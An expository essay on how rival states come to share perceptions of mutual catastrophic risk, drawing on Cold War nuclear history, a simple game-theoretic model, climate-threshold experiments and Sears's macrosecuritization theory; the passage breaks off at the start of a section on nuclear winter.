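# How Rival States Come to Share a Perception of Mutual Catastrophic Risk

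## What it means for rivals to share a perception of catastrophic risk

Rival governments sometimes come to believe that one danger threatens them both. The United States and the Soviet Union came to see nuclear war this way, many governments have come to see epidemics and damage to the atmosphere this way, and the question now arises with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Political scientists study such beliefs because they may lead enemies to hold back from actions they would otherwise have reason to take. A danger can be grave for both sides without producing a shared belief, because one government may overlook it, or may see it but assume that its rival does not.

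Rival states each treat the other's gains in power as a threat to themselves. Trading partners may compete hard without being rivals in this sense. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the collapse of a society, up to human extinction. A risk is mutual if the harm would fall on both rivals, whichever of them caused it. For example, a new disease could escape from a laboratory and spread around the world. A surprise attack becomes a mutual risk if the victim can still strike back or if fallout reaches the attacker. Whether a given weapon poses a mutual risk therefore depends on facts about missiles and weather, which rivals may judge differently.

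### Three levels of belief

In a hypothetical case, two rival states, Norland and Sarn, lie in the same valley below a mountain lake held back by a natural wall of rock. Each state is blasting tunnels into its own side of the mountain to shelter its army. If the wall gives way, the flood will drown both capitals, no matter whose explosives broke it.

Suppose that geologists in Norland and Sarn secretly warn their own governments that more blasting may bring the wall down. Neither government publishes the warning, because that would reveal its tunnels. The result is parallel belief, in which both governments believe in the danger but neither knows that the other does. Norland's ministers hear Sarn's explosions at night and conclude that Sarn is ignorant or reckless, and Sarn's ministers conclude the same about Norland.

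Then each government's spies steal the other's report. Each government now believes in the danger and knows that the other believes in it too, which is mutual knowledge. But neither knows that the other has read its report. Norland's ministers therefore reason that Sarn must still think them unaware of the danger, must expect them to go on blasting, and may see little point in stopping alone. Sarn's ministers make the same reasonable mistake about Norland.

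Common knowledge arrives when the two chief geologists read their reports aloud at one table, with both governments in the room. Nobody there has to work through a long chain of reasoning about who knows what. Each minister sees the others listening, and that is enough. Open acknowledgement usually creates common knowledge for this reason, while stolen papers and private hints usually do not. With p standing for "blasting may break the wall", the levels build on one another as follows:

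- Parallel belief: Norland believes p, and Sarn believes p.
- Mutual knowledge: in addition, Norland knows that Sarn believes p, and Sarn knows that Norland believes p.
- Common knowledge: in addition, Norland knows that Sarn knows that Norland believes p, the same holds with the names exchanged, and so does every longer chain of this kind.

Everything in the list can hold even if p is false. At the upper levels, the governments know each other's state of mind, but both may be mistaken about the mountain, so rivals can share a perception of a danger that does not exist.

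Rivals share a perception of risk when they have mutual knowledge or common knowledge of a mutual risk. Parallel belief is not enough, because a government will often restrain itself only if it expects its rival to do the same. If Norland thinks Sarn does not see the risk, it cannot expect Sarn to restrain itself.

### Four things a perception can be about

The ministers could still disagree after the meeting at the table. A perception of danger has at least four parts: how large the danger is, whether it threatens both sides, what causes it, and what would reduce it. Norland and Sarn might agree that the wall is weak and the flood would be enormous, while Sarn's engineers insist that their capital is high enough to escape. They might agree that both cities would flood, while Norland blames Sarn's heavier charges and Sarn blames the spring meltwater. Even if they agreed on the cause, Norland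 might ask for a halt to the tunnelling while Sarn proposed to finish quickly and brace the rock.

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, records a case in which only one of these beliefs changed. John Hines, an American analyst of Soviet strategy, interviewed retired Soviet officials during and after the end of the Cold War. One of them was General-Colonel Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chiefs of the General Staff on doctrine. Danilevich recalled that in the early 1980s Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, pressed Moscow to take a harder line against the United States, including possible nuclear strikes. The General Staff responded by explaining what a Soviet strike on the United States would do to Cuba's environment, and Castro's position changed considerably. Castro presumably already knew that nuclear strikes would be terrible for Americans, but he learned from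 the General Staff that Cuba would suffer as well.

Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, found a similar unevenness between the superpowers. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) examined how much the two governments had learned in five areas: the destructive power of nuclear weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries (proliferation), the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's deterrent forces. He also asked how that learning affected the growth of regimes, the sets of norms and rules that states follow in a given field. He argued that no overall regime governed the nuclear relationship, though partial ones constrained it in places, and that the two governments had learned more in some areas than in others.

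Soviet testimony published after Nye wrote helps to show where the two sides differed. Their views on destructive power grew fairly close. Hines (1995) reports in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a doctoral thesis based on the same interviews, that the leading Soviet missile research institute told the defence minister in June 1968 that the country could not win a nuclear war, whether it struck first or second. On control, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, told Hines that the Staff set out in the early 1970s to prevent any unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Nye cites efforts by both countries to reduce the risk of accidental war.

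Soviet and American views of what caused the risk were most alike on proliferation. According to *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study of early Cold War diplomacy for the American research organisation CNA, Moscow had worried mainly about a West German bomb and Washington about a Chinese one. After China's first test, in 1964, both came to fear a cascade, in which each new nuclear state would push its neighbours to follow.

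The American and Soviet governments agreed on how bad a nuclear war would be, but they disagreed about the arms race, force structure and what made war likely. Many American analysts thought that a rough balance of forces was stable. Soviet strategists, according to Hines, thought that only clear superiority was stable, and that the Soviet Union had to hold it to be safe. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), the National Security Archive's introduction to the interviews, describes how each side interpreted the other's missiles. Washington considered the heavy Soviet land-based missiles destabilising. Moscow kept building them because they were cheap and because Soviet geography made submarines hard to deploy. Soviet officers studied satellite photographs of American silos, saw that they were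 thinly covered and close together, and concluded that weapons so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike.

Living through the same crisis does not by itself give rivals a shared understanding of the danger. In *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, Khan and Jacobs (2014) distinguish factual learning, such as learning the effects of a detonation, from inferential learning, which concerns the lessons that governments draw for policy. In 2001 and 2002, India and Pakistan mobilised their armies against each other and stepped back from war. Indian officials concluded that a long mobilisation could force Pakistan to change its policy, while Pakistani officials concluded that their own mobilisation and nuclear weapons had deterred India. Khan and Jacobs found that the two countries still had no mutual understanding of how a war might escalate.

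### What a shared perception is not

A shared perception of risk is easy to confuse with a common interest, but a common interest exists whether or not anybody notices it. Burr and Savranskaya report that Soviet military officials paid no attention to the environmental effects of nuclear war before the 1970s. Americans and Russians had the same interest in a livable climate then, but at least one of their governments had no belief about how nuclear war would affect it, so the two could not share a perception of that risk.

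Mutual vulnerability, in which each side can destroy the other, can go unnoticed. Khan and Jacobs fear that missile defence could hide it from people in South Asia. They call Indian claims of a deployable system questionable at best, yet they think that even a system that let some missiles through could make an uninformed public feel invincible. States can also share a perception of catastrophic risk without being able to destroy each other. Neighbours with no missiles, for example, could both see an approaching epidemic as a catastrophic threat.

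Trust is an expectation about how someone will behave, and enemies can recognise a common danger with very little of it. Allies may also trust each other entirely over a border without having a common catastrophe in mind. McDonnell points out that between 1964 and 1968 the Johnson administration worked with Moscow on the Non-Proliferation Treaty while sending troops to Vietnam to fight communism, with more than 500,000 there at the peak. Both governments expected that any cheating on the treaty's terms for nuclear weapons in Europe would eventually be discovered, so neither had to rely on the other's good faith.

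A signed agreement shows what governments accepted but not why. Two states could limit their missiles purely to save money, without either fearing catastrophe. Motives tend to be mixed. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control to prevent war and, as part of that, to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. Some of the people involved in signing an agreement may not believe in it at all. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet military strongly opposed the concessions in the strategic arms treaties, and that they had to sign "something that our hearts were against".

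### A hard case: the superpowers in the 1970s

Nuclear war seems the clearest example of a mutual catastrophic risk, so it is a good test of the definition. In 1972 the Soviet General Staff held the last of three exercises on the results of an American first strike. Danilevich, who was there, told Hines and colleagues that the modelled attack used 70 per cent of the United States' strategic arsenal. According to the briefing, it would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, destroy 85 per cent of industrial capacity, cut the armed forces to a thousandth of their strength and spread lethal radiation over the European part of the country. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then had to press a button in a drill that included three launches of missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich said Brezhnev was pale, his hand trembled, and he asked the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, several times whether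 this was really just an exercise.

Five years later Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, published "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Can Fight and Win a Nuclear War" in *Commentary*. Americans tended to regard such a war as mutual suicide. According to Pipes, whom Burr and Savranskaya quote, the Soviets believed that the country with the better preparation and strategy could win and survive as a viable society. Pipes had also belonged to Team B, a group of outside experts who examined the CIA's secret material in 1976 and concluded that Soviet leaders believed "nuclear war could be fought and won". He saw the missiles as part of a larger design, and in a 1986 interview (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes, 1986*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting) he described a Soviet Union striving for global hegemony by combined military, political and economic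 means.

If Pipes was right, the superpowers did not even hold parallel beliefs. Both knew that nuclear weapons kill on a vast scale, but only the United States thought a nuclear war would ruin both sides beyond recovery.

Analysts disagree about what Soviet preparations for nuclear war reveal about Soviet beliefs. Those who thought as Pipes did relied on the build-up of missiles and on Soviet military writings, which set out conditions for victory. Hines accepts that Soviet officers trained to fight a nuclear war and that the state built shelters and stocked food. But he reads the shelters as a sign of pessimism, and of a vain hope among members of the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, that they might save themselves. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modelled war in Europe for the General Staff, told him that the Soviet Union kept up the official belief in victory for ideological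 reasons. Hines concludes that American concerns were "ill founded".

Danilevich, the best-placed witness on strategy, said that Soviet leaders understood how catastrophic a nuclear war would be. But he also said of the years before the early 1980s that "we thought that we could win" by striking the Americans and then exploiting Soviet superiority. By his account, after the 1972 model the General Staff planned for a first strike, reasoning that whoever struck first would win. It suppressed the study as bad for morale. Later models assumed that some warheads would fail or miss, which made the projected losses easier to accept. Pipes therefore seems to have been right about much of Soviet doctrine and planning, but probably wrong about what the leaders expected to be left after a nuclear war.

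The Soviet Union did not hold a single view of nuclear war. Nye cites a published exchange from 1965 in which General Talenskii called it a dangerous illusion to think that nuclear war could still serve politics, while Lieutenant-Colonel Rybkin warned that giving up on victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament". The split continued after 1972. Danilevich told Hines that from then until 1990 the political leaders took part in no exercise that involved nuclear weapons. The figures had frightened these leaders most, but they left the planning to officers who went on to use less alarming figures.

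The top leaders of both countries probably held similar beliefs about the size of the danger from the early 1970s. Evidence that each side knew what the other believed is much harder to find. US officials were openly divided about what Soviet leaders believed. The US National Intelligence Estimate of December 1976 described a Soviet doctrine in which a nuclear war could be won. The military intelligence branches went further, while the State Department's intelligence bureau refused to describe Soviet aims in those terms. Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, told Hines that he had not thought Soviet civilian leaders believed in victory. James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, had been unsure whether they believed their own "pep talk". An expert panel had concluded that the Soviet Union had a war-fighting strategy. One of its members told the Boston broadcaster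 WGBH that the Carter administration first rejected this finding, and that a second panel, appointed by the national security adviser, then came to much the same view.

Open acknowledgement of a risk creates common knowledge only among people who think the speaker means it. Brezhnev publicly called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness", according to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*, but the magazine still treated Soviet beliefs as a riddle. Sceptics could explain such statements as an effort to persuade. A note on Soviet strategic writing from Stanford's Hoover Institution holds that from the late 1960s Moscow went to great lengths to convince Americans that it shared their way of thinking about nuclear strategy.

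Virtually all of the Soviet officials whom Hines questioned said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that Americans regarded nuclear war as suicide. Most plausibly, the two sides in the 1970s held parallel beliefs about the scale of the harm, and a few individuals such as Brown had mutual knowledge, but there was no common knowledge. This may have changed later. Rod McDaniel, who served on the National Security Council staff from 1985, told Hines that President Reagan believed the Soviets accepted his view that a nuclear war could not be won.

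Hines took precautions to make his interviews more reliable. He put the same questions to different people where he could, tried to see them alone, and returned to the best informed over several years. He found their answers largely consistent with lectures from the Soviet General Staff academy, which an Afghan officer had copied out in the 1970s, and with the information he had studied for years as an analyst in and around the US government. The General Staff's journal *Military Thought*, most issues of which had been classified, also supported their answers. But the Soviet archives for the period after 1963 stayed virtually closed to him, so he could not check the answers against the files of the Central Committee or the Ministry of Defence. He also warned that people remember selectively and often in ways that flatter themselves.

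This evidence has two notable weaknesses. The account of Brezhnev's trembling hand comes from Danilevich alone, and although he described Brezhnev's fear in similar terms in 1990 and 1992, his repeating it is not independent confirmation. The witnesses also contradicted each other on simpler matters of fact. Two of them told Hines that the Soviet Union had deployed "Dead Hand", an automatic trigger for launching its missiles after an American strike, but two others, one of whom said he had helped to design it, told him that it had never gone into service. Since former officials disagreed about whether the system had been deployed, their memories of what their superiors had privately expected twenty years earlier deserve some caution.

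Documents that surface later can correct such memories. Danilevich said that the General Staff had felt great tension in 1983 but no "war scare". History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* describes Soviet papers, later published by the National Security Archive, that include Politburo-level warnings that autumn about the risk of war from NATO exercises. The papers show how partial one officer's view could be, though they do not prove him wrong, since he was speaking of the General Staff.

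Recollections are most reliable about what a person believed, so they give decent evidence for parallel belief. Higher levels of shared perception depend on what each side thought the other side thought, and interviewers asked too little about that. In 2009 Burr and Savranskaya, crediting the former Pentagon analyst Daniel Ellsberg, listed questions still worth asking the surviving officials, including whether they had ever wondered what top American officials thought Soviet nuclear strategy was.

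## When fear of a shared danger outweighs fear of the rival

Two governments can both see the same catastrophic risk and still act in ways that make the catastrophe more likely. Each also fears the other, and the first to stop may end up at its rival's mercy. Whether a government stops depends on how strong each fear is and on what it expects the other to do. A small model with invented numbers makes this precise.

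### A model of two rivals

Norland and Sarn, the two states below the mountain lake, can each race, which here means blasting more tunnels for their armies, or restrain themselves and stop. A state that races alone gains a military advantage worth 20 points, and its rival loses 20. If both or neither race, no one gains an advantage. If the wall breaks, each state loses 100 points in the flood, whoever caused it. The probability of a flood is 0 if neither state races, q if one does and p if both do.

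A state's expected result is its gain or loss from the rivalry minus 100 times the probability of a flood. Racing alone is therefore worth 20 − 100q, and stopping alone is worth −20 − 100q. If both states race, each can expect −100p, and if both stop, each gets 0. The table gives one state's expected points for four pairs of p and q.

| q | p | Both stop | Race alone | Stop alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
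| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | −30 | −20 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | −10 | −50 | −40 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | −10 | −50 | −60 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | −30 | −40 |

With q at 0.1 and p at 0.2, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. If Sarn stops, Norland gets 10 by racing and 0 by stopping. If Sarn races, Norland gets −20 by racing and −30 by stopping. Sarn faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets −20, although each would have got 0 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared perception of the risk does not change it. Even if the two governments agreed in public that their race carries a one-in-five chance of drowning both capitals, each would still do better by racing.

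With q at 0.3 and p at 0.4, Norland no longer wants to race alone, since that would bring −10. But if Sarn races, Norland still does better by racing (−40) than by stopping (−50). This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will hold back only if it expects the other to. Let x be the probability Norland assigns to Sarn stopping. Stopping is then worth −50(1 − x) to Norland, and racing is worth −10x − 40(1 − x). The two are equal when x is one half, so Norland stops only if it thinks Sarn is more likely than not to stop.

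Suppose each government gives the other a 40 per cent chance of stopping. Norland expects −30 from stopping and −28 from racing, so it races. Sarn makes the same calculation and races too. Both face a 40 per cent chance of the flood, though both feared it and neither wanted to race alone.

The levels of belief matter because x depends on them. Under parallel belief, x is close to 0 because Norland thinks Sarn is unaware of the danger. Under mutual knowledge, x may stay low because Norland thinks Sarn still expects Norland to race. Common knowledge removes both reasons for pessimism, but it does not guarantee restraint, because racing is still each side's best response if it expects the other to race.

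If q stays at 0.3 and p rises to 0.6, Norland does better by holding back even if Sarn races. A second racer would double the chance of the flood, so Norland would rather lose the military advantage (−50) than join in (−60). Norland doesn't need to trust Sarn or know what Sarn believes, so parallel belief is enough.

Showing fear can also hurt a state. With q at 0.1 and p at 0.4, each state wants to race if the other stops and to stop if the other races, which game theorists call chicken. If Sarn learns that Norland is frightened enough to give way, Sarn has a good reason to keep blasting, so mutual knowledge helps the bolder state.

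To state the thresholds generally, let G be the gain from racing alone, L the loss from being raced against, and C the harm from the catastrophe.

- Stopping is the best answer to a rival that stops if q is greater than G/C.
- Stopping is the best answer to a rival that races if p − q is greater than L/C.

With Norland's numbers both thresholds are 0.2. A state that meets both stops whatever its rival does, and a state that meets neither always races. If it meets only the condition on q, it is in an assurance game, and it will stop only if x is greater than

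(L − C(p − q)) / (L − C(p − q) + Cq − G).

Fear of the rival enters this formula through L, which governments can reduce without changing anyone's mind about the danger. Suppose Norland could verify what Sarn was doing and catch its blasting early enough to lose only 12 points instead of 20. With q at 0.3 and p at 0.4, Norland would then only need to believe that the chance of Sarn's restraint was above one in six.

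A worse catastrophe lowers both thresholds, with one exception. If one racer creates the whole danger, so that p equals q, a state whose rival is racing does not reduce the risk by stopping, however bad the catastrophe. It will stop only if it thinks the rival is likely enough to stop too. When p and q are both 0.3, that probability must exceed two in three if C is 100, but only one in fifteen if C is 1,000.

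### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Unlike Norland and Sarn, real governments dispute the probabilities. Economists who study climate change have found that it matters a great deal which quantity is uncertain. Scott Barrett set out the theory in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. If countries face a known threshold and crossing it would be damaging enough, it is in each country's own interest to do its share once the others do theirs. Treaties can then hold without punishments, since "nature herself enforces an agreement".

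In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the idea on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, without telling them that climate change had inspired the game. The students played in groups of ten, and each had €11 to buy poker chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each, and up to ten more cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Each player also had €20 that could not be spent on chips, so that nobody would finish in debt. Before buying, the players each proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone could see the proposals and pledges, but they were not binding.

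If all ten players buy 15 chips, each spends €6, gets €7.50 back from the pool and avoids the €15 loss. If one player buys nothing while the others still buy 15 each, that player saves €6 but gets 75 cents less from the pool and loses the €15. This makes it an assurance game, in which a player should contribute if they trust the other nine to do so and keep the money if they expect them to fall well short.

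When the players knew both the threshold and the loss, eight of the ten groups reached the threshold of 150 chips. In each of the other two, a single player gave far less than promised. Another ten groups knew the threshold but knew only that the loss was equally likely to be any amount between €10 and €20, and all ten reached the threshold. Groups did much worse when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. They bought 77 on average, and nine out of ten bought too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The tenth cut its risk to 93 per cent. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, three groups out of ten cut their risk, to 91, 86 and 80 per cent. A computerised spinning wheel then set the threshold, and all four groups that had a chance of avoiding the loss still incurred it.

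The collapse occurs because each player gains by holding back. Suppose a group aims for 200 chips, which would make it safe. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves 95 cents, after subtracting the 5 cents it would have earned. The threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 100 chips, so the missing chip raises the risk of losing €15 by one percentage point, which costs the player 15 cents on average. As players hold back, soon no group is near 200. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't change this, because the average loss is still €15.

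When the players knew the threshold, 98 per cent gave at least what they had pledged. When they did not, they proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips rather than 152, but 82 per cent gave less than they had pledged. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said they had made their proposals largely to get others to contribute.

In a later study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty about the threshold cooperation can survive. In theory, players can still cooperate if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 15.8 chips, which is €15 divided by 95 cents. With a range of 10 chips (145 to 155), four groups out of ten made themselves safe and the other six kept at least a 30 per cent chance of escape. No group escaped with a range of 20 (140 to 160) or 30. The share of players who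 kept their pledges fell from 98 per cent with a known threshold to 80, 55 and 46 per cent at these three ranges, and to 18 per cent at a range of 100.

The change between a range of 10 and a range of 20 is striking and occurs where the theory predicts. But the 2014 figures for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same sessions. That would leave 30 new groups, from the same laboratory and student population. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews several such experiments and confirms the general pattern. It also reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing no threshold.

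In Norland's terms, a known edge makes q large, because one more charge will break the wall. A blurred edge spreads the same danger over many charges, so each adds only a little risk but brings the same advantage. Experts from both states could agree that the wall can break and on how many people would drown, but their governments could still be in a prisoner's dilemma because nobody could tell them how much blasting was too much.

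The most important difference between ten students in a computer laboratory and rival states is that the students feared a shared danger but not one another. A player who held back chips saved money but gained no power over the others. The failures therefore probably carry over to rivals better than the successes do. If strangers with nothing against one another could not cooperate once the threshold became uncertain, rivals are unlikely to find it easier. The students' success with a known threshold does not show that rivals would also succeed.

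States have some advantages over the students. They can negotiate for years and watch what others do before going further, whereas the students chose once, after five practice rounds. States can also punish each other, and Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade penalties where fear of the threshold will not hold an agreement together. A few large states may also matter more than any one student did. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* argues that cuts by emitters such as China and the United States are indispensable, so each has reason to act if it is confident that enough others will.

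The students also had advantages that governments lack. They knew the exact range, they knew that every value in it was equally likely, and they all watched the wheel spin. Rival governments have to argue about the range as well, often relying on experts the other side does not trust.

### Sears's theory of why great powers fail

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why governments so rarely act on threats to everyone's survival. He defended his dissertation on the question at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), and died the following March.

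Sears started from securitization, a concept from the Copenhagen School of security studies. An issue is securitized when somebody presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts that it justifies extraordinary measures. Macrosecuritization is the same process applied to a threat to all humanity. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), which set out the idea, notes that the school had concentrated on states and similar groups. Such groups easily cast one another as threats, and it is harder to find an audience for claims about the security of anything larger.

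Sears asked why the great powers agreed that nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter called for extraordinary action, but never agreed on climate change or the international control of atomic energy (summarised in Belfield 2023, *Nathan Sears*). His answer is that two security narratives compete for leaders' attention. In humanity securitization, humankind must survive, the threat is the weapon or technology, and the remedy is joint control. In national securitization, the nation must survive, the threat is a rival who may get the weapon first, and the remedy is to stay ahead. If the great powers adopt the national narrative, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the danger, and macrosecuritization (agreement that a shared danger calls for extraordinary action) fails.

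Three variables decide which narrative prevails: the stability of the distribution of power between states, the interests of domestic groups and their power to press their view of the threat on the government, and political leaders' beliefs about threats. In the two-state model, an unstable distribution of power would raise G and L, because a lead is worth more when the ranking is unsettled. Leaders' beliefs determine q, p and C. Domestic groups affect all of these, since generals and scientists give leaders different estimates. The comparison also suggests a gap in Sears's theory, which has little on x, the confidence that the other side will stop. Two governments that both adopted the humanity narrative could still fail because they lacked that confidence.

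Some critics doubt that the two narratives are opposed. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that protecting humanity will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. The model supports this view, because Norland and Sarn will both stop if the flood is likely enough, even though neither cares about the other's citizens. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry about the humanity narrative itself. They warn that treating ever more risks as matters of security may lead to planet-wide surveillance and pre-emptive policing, and a rival government is bound to ask who would run such a system.

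Belfield also doubted that biological weapons belonged on Sears's list of successes, since the Soviet Union cheated on the treaty, and he thought limits on missile defence should have been included.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The first of Sears's three detailed cases is the attempt, between 1942 and 1946, to put atomic energy under international control. Scientists who worked on the American bomb saw the danger before the bomb was ready. Their Jeffries Report, quoted in course slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), compared the world to two machine gunners in a small room. The gunners share a danger, but each also has a reason to fire first.

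On 15 November 1945, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, declared that there was no defence against atomic weapons and that saving civilisation required international control. A committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, and a panel under David Lilienthal, a public-power administrator, then worked out a scheme, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as the key author. In their March 1946 report, they argued that inspectors alone could never police the world's atomic plants. They proposed an international authority that would run every dangerous stage of the work, starting with mining.

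Truman's delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a revised version to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he told it, in a speech that Lewis-Jones quotes. Baruch had added swift punishment for violators, which no Security Council veto could block. The United States would give up its bombs in stages once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then settle the means of control.

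Each side had proposed an order of events in which it would not have to stop alone. According to Shils's *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, the Soviet Union rejected the majority's reports of December 1946 and September 1947, and the majority found the Soviet proposals of June 1947 inadequate. After nearly two years, the commission had in effect ended its work.

All three of Sears's variables pointed towards failure. The distribution of power was very unstable, because the war had just destroyed Germany and Japan as great powers and nobody knew how long the American atomic monopoly would last. Inside the United States, the scientists' movement had shaped the official scheme, but in the summer of 1946 Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that cut off exchanges of industrial atomic information with other countries. In the Soviet Union, no independent group could promote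 a humanity narrative. As for leaders' beliefs, Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control. In July 1946 he told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

The 1946 case fits the theory well but tests it only weakly. Sears developed the theory partly from this case, and because every variable pointed the same way, the case cannot show which of them mattered. The argument may also be circular, because the best evidence that national securitization prevailed is that both governments put national power first, which is the outcome the theory should explain. A case in which the variables pointed in different directions would be a stronger test.

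It is also unclear how much either government wanted the plan to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes for control could win broad support, but that this support could be "tenuous and cynical". Some backers of the American plan may have expected Moscow to refuse and take the blame. The Magdeburg students who did not know where the threshold lay did something similar when they proposed high targets to get others to pay. The public proposals of 1946 look much the same whether or not they were sincere. If they were insincere, the two governments were in a prisoner's dilemma and more trust would not have saved the plan. If they were sincere, it was an assurance game that broke down over who should go first.

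### How a danger becomes permanent

The failure of 1946 might have mattered less if the two governments could have tried again once they were more frightened. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, published in the *European Journal of International Relations* in January 2026, argues that by then it was too late. The article appears to be by Matthew Rendall, a lecturer in politics at the University of Nottingham, who wrote after Sears's death that he expected to read the dissertation and draw on it.

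When scientists first built atomic weapons, people disagreed about whether the weapons threatened humanity and whether they called for extraordinary measures. By the time most people accepted that they did, armies, alliances and strategies depended on the weapons, and getting rid of them had become difficult and expensive. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows enough about it to see the need.

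Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but would make the destruction far worse if deterrence ever failed. The article calls the result a "tragedy of the uncommons", because threats that seldom materialise get less attention than they deserve, even when they could be apocalyptic. Each generation enjoys most of the benefits and passes much of the risk on to later ones. Surveys during and since the Cold War found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems.

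A serious risk can look small to people in office. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, it would be about 4 per cent over a four-year term, 10 per cent over ten years and 63 per cent over a century. In the two-state model, a state will answer restraint with restraint only if q exceeds 0.2, so a government looking ten years ahead would keep racing for an advantage that a government looking a century ahead would refuse.

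Others have described the same trap. Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, argues that collective action problems block strong international rules while a technology is new, and that once those problems ease, lock-in gets in the way. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), Uchaev and Kvartalnov of MGIMO University in Moscow examine nuclear weapons and climate change and conclude that policy makers working within a system of states tend to "eternalize" such threats, which seems to mean accepting them as permanent conditions of political life.

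The weak point of the lock-in argument is that a state can keep a technology without being trapped by it. If deterrence does prevent major wars, a government that keeps its weapons may be making a reasonable bet for its own citizens. The 2026 article accepts that this might be a good gamble for them, and calls the weapons a bad bargain only when the interests of all future generations are counted too. A reader who gives less weight to people not yet born could accept every fact in the article and still reject its conclusion.

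### Would Stalin have refused anyway?

The hardest objection to answer, if we explain the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan by beliefs, is that Joseph Stalin would have turned the plan down however much he feared atomic war. He had ordered an all-out programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Bernard Baruch presented the plan, and the first Soviet reactor started up less than a week before the United Nations commission voted on it. The plan would have put foreign managers in charge of Soviet mines and plants, under an authority in which the United States and its friends would have had a majority. For some years only the Americans would have had bombs, and even if they had later given them up, they would still have known how to build them.

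The objection is strong under the model. Suppose that Stalin would have lost 60 points by accepting the plan and being cheated, where Norland loses 20 by being raced against, with q at 0.3 and p at 0.4 as before. He would have accepted only if he put the chance of American good faith above 83 per cent. To accept with no confidence in American good faith, he would have had to believe that a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe by more than 60 percentage points. Nobody in 1946 had grounds for believing that. The United States had about nine bombs that summer, and the Soviet Union had none and could not have reached American cities, so a catastrophe that would ruin both countries was not yet possible.

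But this supports a narrower claim than the objection makes, that the level of fear in 1946 would not have been enough. The case cannot settle whether greater fear would have been, because nobody knows how frightened Stalin was. According to the 2026 article, he seems never even to have considered international control. That would fit a leader who saw no great danger, but also one who saw it and trusted nobody. In September 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, but a leader without a bomb had every reason to say so, whatever he thought. Truman would not give up his atomic bombs first either, so a willing Stalin might not have been enough.

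Later Soviet leaders provide a partial test, because by most accounts they were frightened. Leonid Brezhnev, who had trembled at the exercise of 1972, signed treaties that limited missiles and missile defences, while his General Staff went on planning to strike first. The treaties of the 1970s required far less than Baruch's 1946 plan. Each side kept enough weapons to destroy the other, so a government that found itself cheated would have lost little before it could respond. In the model's terms, L was small, and fear far too weak to secure agreement to Baruch's plan may have been strong enough for these limits.

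## Evidence an adversary will believe: nuclear winter research

In the early 1980s, scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to bring freezing weather to places far from any explosion, an effect they named nuclear winter. This gave each superpower a new reason to fear nuclear war, even if it struck first and met no reply. If the calculations were right, the Soviet General Staff had been wrong to reason after 1972 that whoever struck first would win, because smoke from American cities would ruin Soviet harvests too. But the first calculations came from the West, so Soviet leaders had to decide whether to believe them. American officials had to decide whether the Soviet scientists who endorsed them were sincere.

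### How burning cities could cool the ground

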